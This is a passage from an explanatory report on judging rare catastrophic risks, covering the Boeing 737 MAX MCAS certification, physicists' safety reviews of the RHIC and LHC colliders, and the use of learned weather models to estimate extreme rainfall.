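Boeing could justify a mild hazard class because it expected pilots to correct the fault. FAA guidance often allowed a test pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react, and manufacturers had come to assume this four-second response in their designs. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, and Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome that movement.

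The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support these response times. The three-second figure dated from decades earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which failure is coming, while airline pilots on a routine flight do not expect one. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to respond than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event.

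In late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found this test in at least six internal Boeing documents but found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about it. The MAX's former chief engineer said he had not known of the test until he prepared for an interview with the committee's staff in 2020.

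The faulty sensor also made a quick response less likely. It set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crew had to notice the moving stabiliser among several other apparent problems. Boeing relied on pilots as the backup for MCAS, but one bad sensor could both activate the software and distract the pilots, a common-cause failure.

### A function that grew after its assessment

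Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees, and it acted only when the aircraft had both a high angle of attack and strong g-forces. Flight tests showed that the MAX also handled unacceptably when it approached a stall at low speed. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, because the stabiliser has less effect in slower air. It also dropped the g-force requirement, since an aircraft can stall at low speed without strong g-forces. A single false sensor reading could now start a movement lasting about nine seconds.

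If the false reading continued after the pilots had corrected the movement, MCAS could activate again. Boeing considered several activations no worse than one because it assumed the crew would fully undo each of them. In June 2016 a Boeing employee wrote in an email that a pilot fighting MCAS might gradually end up with the stabiliser far out of position, but did not otherwise consider it a safety issue. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

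Revision C of the software operated only at high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing's engineers had decided that high speed was the critical case, so they saw no need to update the analysis.

Boeing used similar reasoning about the sensors. Its analysis of combined failures covered one case, in which one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing already rated this case as catastrophic and considered it extremely improbable, so it did not revise the analysis when it introduced MCAS. It did not analyse a false reading from one sensor alone because that seemed less serious than the combined failure, even though it was much more likely and MCAS had made it deadly.

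### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, some Boeing employees decided on the FAA's behalf whether the company's designs met the rules. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's programme. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to cover all of Boeing's airliners. Developers of frontier AI also assess their own models, though in most cases no regulator has delegated the task to them.

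At first the FAA delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and it added others later. Its staff knew that MCAS existed, but the documents gave them an incomplete and partly outdated description:

| Document | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| MCAS system safety documents | The FAA first kept them for its own review, then delegated them to Boeing |
| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment | Boeing did not update them for low-speed MCAS |
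| Functional hazard assessment, which assigns the severity classes | The FAA received a summary, without the detailed analysis and some important assumptions |
| Analysis of single and multiple failures | Boeing kept it as an internal document |
| Pilots' operating manual | Boeing removed MCAS from the draft in 2016, with FAA approval |

Boeing had split the description of MCAS among several documents because many of the documents were revisions of those for the previous 737. FAA rules encouraged this, because they treated the MAX as a change to an existing aircraft and required a new assessment only of the parts the change affected.

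The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed was not fully aware of MCAS either. Most MAX pilots did not learn that MCAS existed until after the first crash. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group about the extension of MCAS to low speeds. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

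### An estimate of 15 more crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on what to do if the stabiliser moved on its own. The order did not mention MCAS. The agency later explained that an unfamiliar name could have confused crews in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the order was clearly insufficient. She said an MCAS fault looked different to pilots from the problem in the instructions, and that they needed training to recognise it.

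On 3 December 2018, FAA staff estimated how many accidents MCAS would cause if nobody fixed it. They assumed that the fleet would have 4,800 aircraft and a life of 45 years, and that 99 crews in 100 would handle the fault correctly. They still expected about 15 more fatal accidents. The public learned of this estimate a year later, at a House hearing.

The FAA planned to accept that risk only until Boeing finished the new software it was already working on, and it let the MAX keep flying in the meantime. The agency's procedure was to compare the risk during the wait with a guideline, and over a few months this risk looked small. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, fifteen accidents would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 350 aircraft flying for six months add up to 175 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash in that time would be about 2%.

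This reassuring figure depends on assuming that only one fault in a hundred leads to a crash, which implies nearly two faults in those six months. By December 2018 crews had faced the fault on two known flights, both of the same Lion Air aircraft. On the first, an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. The next day's crew had no such help and crashed. The FAA's instructions should have improved crews' chances, but if even one crew in ten still failed, the chance of a crash within six months would have been about one in six.

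The Ethiopian Airlines crash came 14 weeks after the estimate. The pilots cut electric power to the stabiliser, as instructed, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Most other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, defended the decision to keep the MAX flying. Committee staff asked him whether he saw serious warning signs in what the agency had learned after the Lion Air crash, including the reliance on one sensor. He said he had not, because the design relied on pilots to intervene. TEPCO had set aside its flood estimate as too uncertain. The FAA acted as if its own estimate was reliable enough to keep the MAX in service, although it depended on an assumption about pilots that already looked doubtful.

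The Joint Authorities Technical Review proposed that, after a fatal accident, the FAA should accept only 10% to 25% of the risk it normally allows while a fix is pending. This would make the FAA act sooner, but a stricter limit helps little if the risk estimate is far too low.

### Would more FAA involvement have helped?

Regulators in most countries delegate some certification work, partly because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand new designs. The FAA's acting head told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Airliners certified in this way have also been very safe. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. In more than ten years, only one passenger had died in an accident on a US airline.

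The reviewers thought that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA supervised it properly. For the MAX, they found that the FAA had too few experienced engineers, and they saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the agency. Boeing's procedures also required these employees to try to resolve problems inside the company before contacting the FAA's experts.

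They believed that FAA involvement would probably have led Boeing to make MCAS safer. This is plausible, since an engineer who saw the whole design might well have objected to its dependence on one sensor. But after the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew about this dependence and still trusted pilots to cope. Keeping the documents would have helped only if someone at the agency had also questioned the severity class.

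In February 2021 the Transportation Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, published an audit of the certification. According to AVweb, the auditors found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that FAA guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing models. They concluded that weaknesses in guidance and certification had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, AIN reported in *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

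After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA each reviewed MCAS and found that it complied with the regulations. The House committee's staff argued that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system itself was flawed. The committee's Republicans called the staff report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the international reviewers, who had no stake in American party politics, also warned that compliance does not guarantee safety. They found that Boeing had not followed its own design instructions, because it relied on pilots before trying to remove the hazard or add warnings.

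### The reforms and delegation in 2026

The MAX returned to service after the FAA lifted its grounding in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilots lose control.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts for it, and manufacturers may not interfere with these employees' work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate its findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. This last provision directly addresses the four-second assumption, though FAA staff still have to recognise which features are critical.

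The 2021 audit found that the FAA still did not thoroughly oversee Boeing's designated employees and had limited engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). Shepardson (2021) reported for Reuters that the FAA had agreed to carry out all 14 of the auditors' recommendations.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect that September, also revised the agency's general rule on rare failures. The new rule adds the hazardous class to the text of the regulation and expressly forbids designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic. It also sets stricter requirements for hidden faults, which can remain unnoticed until another part fails. Aviation Week's *New FAA Safety Rules Address Long-Standing NTSB Concerns* (2024) says the changes address four recommendations that the NTSB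 made after three accident investigations. The rule would have prohibited MCAS's reliance on one sensor if Boeing had rated a false activation as catastrophic. However, FAA guidance already discouraged such designs, and engineers can still rate a failure as less severe than it is.

Boeing still does certification work for the FAA, and in 2025 the agency renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. Inspecting each finished aircraft and issuing its airworthiness certificate is a separate task, which the FAA took back from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing these certificates in alternate weeks. Such inspections can catch manufacturing faults, like the missing bolts that let a panel blow out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024. They would not reveal a wrong severity class, because the aircraft would still match the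 approved design.

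## Particle colliders and the risk of destroying the Earth

Regulators based the aircraft limit of one in a billion flight hours on the accident record of earlier airliners. Physicists judging whether an experiment could destroy the Earth had no such record and could never collect one. The experiments use particle colliders, which accelerate two beams of subatomic particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008, collides protons or lead nuclei in a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border. It belongs to CERN, a laboratory run by a group of mostly European governments.

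Before each collider started, critics asked whether its collisions could set off an unstoppable process. Physicists answered that this could not happen. They were almost certainly right, but some of their early reassurances contained mistakes, and no outside regulator had the job of checking them.

### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

Ordinary atomic nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. "Strange matter" would also contain many of a third kind, called strange quarks, and some theorists have suggested it might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, which are positively charged, and might turn them into more strange matter until it had consumed the planet. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a law review article on the collider disputes, quotes the astronomer Martin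 Rees's description of the result as "an inert hyperdense sphere about one hundred metres across".

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, list four conditions for a collider to destroy the Earth by making strange matter. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it (strangelets) must last long enough to do harm, a collision must be able to make one, and that strangelet must have a negative charge. They considered each condition unlikely. A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) adds that a sufficiently short-lived strangelet would vanish before it could start a chain reaction.

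Vacuum decay would be worse. Physicists think that empty space has a structure and could exist in different states, much as water can be liquid or ice. If space is not already in its lowest-energy state, a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a lower-energy state. That region would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path, on Earth and far beyond.

Critics of the LHC worried most about black holes. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, two colliding protons can't form one, because the gravity between them is far too weak. Some newer theories add extra dimensions of space, which would make gravity much stronger at very short distances, and the LHC might then produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expect such holes to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, but nobody had directly observed this radiation when the LHC started. Critics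 feared that a hole might fail to evaporate, settle inside the Earth and grow.

### Nature's own collisions

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and many hit the Earth with more energy than the LHC can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimate that more than 30 billion trillion cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed, about 100,000 times the number of proton collisions planned for the LHC's two main detectors. The Sun has had about a billion times the planned number. If these collisions could destroy a planet or a star, they should already have done so.

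However, a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving at high speed. Collider beams meet head-on and may produce something that hardly moves. An electrically neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass through the Earth, while a slow one from the LHC might stay inside it. Similarly, a fast strangelet might break up against other nuclei before doing any harm.

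Physicists therefore looked for places where dangerous products would slow down. White dwarfs and neutron stars are collapsed stars, dense enough to stop even a neutral black hole. Ellis and colleagues argue that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed these stars, yet astronomers observe white dwarfs and neutron stars far older than that would allow.

*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) assessed the risk from strangelets by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If these collisions produced strangelets, some would be slow, and new stars would sweep them up and explode. Astronomers see only a few stellar explosions per galaxy in a thousand years, so the paper put the risk of a quick catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten years below 2 in 100 million. Jaffe and colleagues derived other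 limits from the Moon, where about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have taken place.

Each limit depends on assumptions about strangelets, a form of matter that nobody has seen. If only gold nuclei colliding at RHIC's energy can make them, the Moon's survival doesn't show that RHIC is safe. Nor does the rate of stellar explosions if strangelets decay before they reach a star, because a strangelet made at RHIC might still last long enough to cause a disaster. Dar and colleagues conceded that somebody could always invent a hypothesis that defeated their argument, but thought it would have to be extremely contrived.

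### Reviews by physicists

The RHIC controversy began in July 1999, when *Scientific American* published a letter from Walter Wagner asking whether the collider might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not. He mentioned strangelets as a speculative possibility but called a strangelet disaster implausible. As press interest grew, Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to write a report.

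| Review | Origin | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| RHIC review, 1999 | Brookhaven's director requested it | Four physicists from MIT, Yale and the Institute for Advanced Study |
| Strangelet paper, 1999 | Written at CERN | Three CERN theorists |
| CERN report, 2003 | CERN's management requested it | A panel that CERN's 2008 report calls independent |
| CERN report, 2008 | CERN's management requested it | Five physicists, four of them at CERN |
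| Black-hole paper, 2008 | Scientific article for a peer-reviewed journal | Steven Giddings, and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN, who also co-wrote the 2008 report |

The reviewers from MIT and Yale were not Brookhaven employees, but the laboratory had chosen them. The reviewers at CERN had a more direct interest in the outcome. Johnson quotes a 2008 talk by Mangano, who said most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". A physicist with this worry can still do honest and careful work, but is not the obvious choice to judge the risk.

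Some physicists shared this concern. Francesco Calogero wrote in 2000 that most colleagues he had discussed the matter with seemed to care more about public relations than about complete objectivity. He suggested that one team should assess the risk as objectively as possible while another tried to show that the experiment was dangerous, and that each should criticise the other's work.

Only the laboratories and the governments that paid for them had the power to require this. Johnson points out that no agency set safety standards that a collider could break. CERN answers to a council of its member states, and its treaties protect it from legal action in France and Switzerland.

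### How small is small enough?

Kent (2003), a physicist at Cambridge, asked in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. He found that nobody seemed to have examined this question seriously. The only earlier limit he could find was in a 1959 magazine interview, in which the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have halted the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, thought Compton had made the figure up.

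The first version of the RHIC review used numbers almost as casually. On one set of assumptions, its evidence from the Moon ruled out only risks above about 1 in 10,000, which the review called "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the revised version dropped the phrase. Its improved calculations gave limits from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, but it said it was not trying to decide what limit was acceptable. It relied instead on theoretical arguments, which it described as compelling on their own.

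According to Kent, the US government had already authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original review. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again, and in April 2003 its website still linked to the uncorrected version.

Dar and colleagues had made a similar mistake. They concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But at a risk of 2 in 100 million per decade, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%.

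Kent multiplied the same limit by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. He thought no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He argued that a 2-in-100-million chance of killing everyone should be at least as unacceptable, because people reasonably dislike gambles with very large losses. Alvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN group, told *New Scientist* that multiplying the risk by the global population was "absurd". But risk analysts routinely do this multiplication, and De Rújula would have had to explain why it fails when the number of people is large.

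Kent took a stricter standard from British policy on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the annual risk below one in a million for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Applied to the whole population, the same standard would allow a risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a million billion. Counting the people who might live over the next billion years would lower the limit to about 10⁻²².

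A limit of 2 in 100 million means only that a larger risk would have left visible evidence. These figures do not show that RHIC was dangerous, and Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero. He was asking whether the evidence from the sky would be reassuring enough by itself.

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which any risk would be acceptable if it were smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year would not be excused by the fact that everyone will die of something. He took more seriously the objection that he had ignored the benefits of research, which might include discoveries that save many lives. But he argued that benefits can make a risk worth taking without making it negligible, and the laboratories had claimed that the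 risk was negligible.

Kent argues more convincingly for agreeing on a risk limit in advance, with experts who have no stake in the experiment, than for any particular number. His two limits differ by a factor of ten million because of a disputed view about the value of future generations.

### Judges and the black hole

Opponents of the LHC had no regulator to turn to, so they went to court. In 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii under the National Environmental Policy Act, which also governed environmental review of the Macondo well. They wanted the US government, which had helped to fund the LHC, to study the collider's environmental effects. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because American involvement was too limited for the Act to apply. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in politics.

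CERN's immunity blocked a suit in Switzerland. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request in an email that gave no reasons. A German plaintiff tried to make her government use its CERN membership to stop the experiment, and lost. Appeals in the American and German cases failed in 2010. None of these courts decided whether the collider was safe.

Johnson argues that courts can stop an activity merely because it is too risky. In 1946 an American appeals court sided with a railway that wanted to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up a mine, because a landslide might hit a train. The judges wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

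A judge in the LHC case would find the usual tests much harder to apply. Before ordering a temporary halt, an American court compares the harm to each side and asks whether the claim raises serious questions. The loss of the Earth outweighs any delay to research, so the decision depends on whether the plaintiffs' physics raises serious questions, and the judge might have only ten days before the hearing. Expert witnesses would not settle this, since in Johnson's view they all fear for either their livelihoods or their lives. Courts also ask whether an expert's theory is testable and widely accepted. Here, testing the theory means running the experiment, and the plaintiffs claim that the whole field has misjudged the risk.

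Comparing costs and benefits doesn't help much either, because the result depends on arbitrary inputs. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, assumed a 1-in-10-million risk of it each year, and calculated that RHIC would leave society $100 million worse off. Johnson lowered Posner's value for a life from $50,000 to $35,000 and raised the yearly research benefit from $250 million to $350 million. With these equally arbitrary inputs, the calculation gives a gain of $1.1 billion.

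Johnson proposes that judges examine how likely the safety work is to be wrong. They can look for weak theoretical foundations, faulty work, credulity and neglect, or bias among the people who did it. A judge doesn't need to understand black holes to find out who chose the reviewers and whether they had made mistakes before.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why the chance of such an error matters so much. When scientists calculate the probability of a catastrophe, their figure is correct only if their argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The vertical bar means "given that", so P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The full probability is

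P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is. The calculation is then

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's own figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

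| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| Zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100 |

Once the claimed risk is tiny, lowering it further hardly changes the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano said in a talk at Oxford that the probability of a black-hole disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Replacing one in a billion with that figure in the example would still leave the total at one in a million. For common risks, such as the 1 in 100 in the last row, the correction makes almost no difference.

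When a report puts the risk at one in a billion, correcting for error nearly always raises the estimate, because the true risk could be only slightly lower than the report claims but could be much higher.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into those of theory, model and calculation. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because the physics of his time did not include radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A calculation error can be as simple as confusing imperial and metric units, which destroyed a NASA Mars probe in 1999. An argument is sound only if it avoids all three errors,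 so P(A) is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate given the theory, times the chance that the calculations are correct.

To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues began with retractions, in which a journal withdraws a published paper. About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database had been retracted. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat such rates as a minimum for serious flaws. They also considered hospital staff, who get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them, and guessed that careful scientists might make a mistake in one in a thousand simple calculations.

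The strangelet paper by Dar and colleagues takes about 30 steps to reach its limit on the risk. If each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is far larger than the 2-in-100-million risk it is supposed to rule out.

These flaw rates are rough and probably overstate the problem for physics. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the hard sciences may be more reliable than applied ones, and many errors don't affect a paper's conclusion. A wrong drug dose is also much easier to miss than an error in a paper that hostile readers are checking line by line.

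The risk that remains if the argument fails is even harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought it would be "overly bold" to assume this without a substantial argument, and concluded that CERN's report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

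They point out that their reasoning also applies to their own paper. Even a reader who gives their method only a 10% chance of being right, and would otherwise take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, should raise that estimate to about one in 10 million.

### Survival as evidence

The argument from cosmic rays may contain a flaw of this kind. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. If natural collisions destroyed 999 of every thousand planets, the inhabitants of the remaining one would still look back on billions of years without a disaster. The Earth's long survival is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and so are the years RHIC and the LHC have run without harm.

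This problem is most serious for vacuum decay. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees calculated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions had occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected the Earth by now. RHIC was planned to produce 200 billion collisions, so the risk seemed to be below 2 in 10³⁶. But if one of the cosmic-ray collisions had destroyed the surrounding space, nobody would be here to do the calculation.

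Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the bias by using the date of the Earth's formation. They argued that if catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed relatively late. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a planet less than once in a billion years on average. According to Ord and colleagues, this implied that the annual risk from colliders was less than one in a trillion.

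*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* disputes this calculation. If catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet that forms late is just as likely to survive its next few billion years as one that forms early. So the Earth's age is evidence about that rate only if the catastrophes also prevent new planets from forming. Vacuum decay would prevent this, but a strangelet that consumed one planet would not stop others from forming. This criticism undermines the new limit for most of the feared events, but it does not restore the old argument from the Earth's survival.

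The evidence from distant stars avoids the bias, because if cosmic rays were destroying white dwarfs elsewhere in the galaxy, people on Earth could still be alive to notice the missing stars.

### Several arguments and no known mechanism

Physicists had more than one argument that the LHC was safe. Ellis and colleagues argue that any particles able to form a black hole should also allow it to decay, even without Hawking radiation. If the black hole were stable, it would probably carry an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, yet both still exist. A black hole could lose its charge only through a process very similar to Hawking radiation, but it could be stable only if Hawking radiation did not occur.

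Even so, Giddings and Mangano then considered a black hole that was stable and neutral. In some theories, it would grow too slowly to destroy the Earth before the end of the planet's natural life. In the others, similar black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that still exist.

Ord and colleagues praise this approach because each argument covers some cases where another fails. If three independent arguments each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong once in a billion cases. But the arguments could share a mistake, just as two diesel generators can share bad fuel. If one error in twenty affected all three, they would fail together about once in 20,000 cases. Kent makes a similar point about the RHIC review, in which the evidence from cosmic rays depended partly on the theory it was meant to support.

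The lack of a plausible mechanism also helps to answer Ord and colleagues. Even if a paper on black hole safety contains an error, a black hole could harm the Earth only if it formed, survived, lost its charge and grew quickly, yet left dense stars intact. Estimating the chance of disaster at below 0.15% therefore seems less bold than they suggest. But unfamiliar physics can change which mechanisms seem plausible. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's assumptions for ruling out black holes at existing colliders.

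Some critics object that if we worried about such unlikely errors, we could do almost nothing, not even drop a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that no known mechanism connects dropping a pencil with the end of the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. Philosophers call a related problem "Pascal's mugging", in which somebody demands a sacrifice by threatening an enormous but absurdly unlikely harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this objection as it applies to AI, where it has less force because people claim probabilities of disaster that are far from tiny.

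Physicists could test parts of the theory behind strangelets. Ellis and colleagues used RHIC's results to check how heavy nuclei produce particles when they collide. The measurements fitted a simple model that treats the collision as a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, in which a strangelet would be about as likely to form as an ice cube. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot, so they should be even less likely to produce one. Ellis and colleagues expected the first thousand heavy-ion collisions at the LHC to be enough for an initial test of the model there. These measurements tested an assumption behind the safety argument without requiring a catastrophe, though they could not rule out every unknown form of matter.

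## AI weather models and extremes missing from their training data

Physicists assessing RHIC and the LHC could draw on billions of years of natural collisions, but an engineer designing a dam usually has only a few decades of rainfall measurements from which to estimate the size of a storm that may come once in 10,000 years. Some analysts hope to fill the gap with thousands of years of weather simulated by learned models, which are trained on data instead of following rules written by engineers. This works only if a model can produce realistic storms stronger than any in its training data, and experiments so far have given conflicting results about how well models do this.

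### Estimating a storm that nobody has recorded

The return period of a storm is the average time between storms at least that large. A 100-year storm has a 1% chance of happening in any year, so the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 40%. An 80-year record has less than a 1% chance of containing a 10,000-year storm, so engineers have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

Extreme value theory gives them a curve for doing this. Suppose they take the wettest day of each year. Under fairly general conditions, the maxima of long periods follow one family of curves, the generalised extreme value distribution, whatever the pattern of ordinary daily rainfall. Three numbers determine the curve. The location μ reflects a typical yearly maximum, the scale σ reflects how much the maxima vary, and the shape ξ determines how quickly storms become rarer as they get larger. The T-year return level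 is the rainfall that any given year has a 1-in-T chance of exceeding:

z = μ + (σ/ξ) × [(−ln(1 − 1/T))^(−ξ) − 1].

For long return periods, the T-year rainfall level is very close to μ + (σ/ξ) × (T^ξ − 1). Rainfall has an upper limit if ξ is negative but none if ξ is positive, in which case enormous storms are less rare than one might expect from ordinary ones.

A hypothetical rain gauge has 80 years of records, and the best fit to its yearly maxima is μ = 60 mm, σ = 15 mm and ξ = 0.1. The 10,000-year storm would then bring 60 + 150 × (2.51 − 1), or about 287 mm, of rain in a day. But with only 80 yearly maxima, the shape parameter ξ is uncertain by roughly 0.15 in either direction.

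| Shape ξ | 10-year storm (mm) | 100-year storm (mm) | 10,000-year storm (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 92 | 122 | 171 |
| 0.1 | 98 | 148 | 287 |
| 0.25 | 105 | 189 | 600 |

The estimates for the ten-year storm differ by only 13 mm, but the largest estimate for the 10,000-year storm is 3.5 times the smallest. If the engineer designs for 287 mm and the true shape parameter is 0.25, a storm will exceed her design about once in 520 years. The table understates the uncertainty because its estimates are based on known values of μ and σ and an unchanging climate.

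### Probable maximum precipitation

American engineers have mostly avoided this calculation for their most dangerous structures. According to the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), they have designed such structures for more than 75 years to withstand floods from "probable maximum precipitation" (PMP), traditionally defined as the greatest rainfall possible at a given place over a given time. The United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams and 50 nuclear power plants, and many are near or past the end of their design life.

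*Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (Paciorek and Cooley, 2025) describes the usual method of estimating extreme precipitation. Analysts collect the largest storms on record and judge where else each one could have happened. They then increase each storm's moisture to the maximum and adjust for mountains. Using storms from a wide region makes better use of the evidence than relying on one local gauge. But the method doesn't estimate how likely such extremes are, and it starts from past storms, much as TEPCO's design tsunami started from past earthquakes.

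The estimates are also old. National work on them stopped in 1999, and the National Academies found that some regions had gone more than 60 years without an update. According to a summary by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the National Academies study also found little scientific basis for assuming that rainfall has an upper limit.

The National Academies therefore proposed to redefine PMP as a depth of rainfall that has an extremely low probability of being exceeded in any year, in a specified climate. Under the old definition, designers who met the PMP did not have to plan for a larger storm. The new definition allows for one, so somebody has to choose an acceptable probability and estimate the corresponding rainfall, a calculation that worked badly for the invented gauge.

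The 2024 National Academies study *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* recommends simulating enough weather that the rarest storms appear in the output. In the short term, it calls for better data and better reconstructions of past storms. Later, climate models with a resolution of about a kilometre would produce the estimates of probable maximum precipitation (PMP). *15 U.S.C. § 8562* requires NOAA to consult users on a plan to update PMP within six years of the study, by 2030, and at least every ten years after that.

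### Why speed attracts hazard analysts

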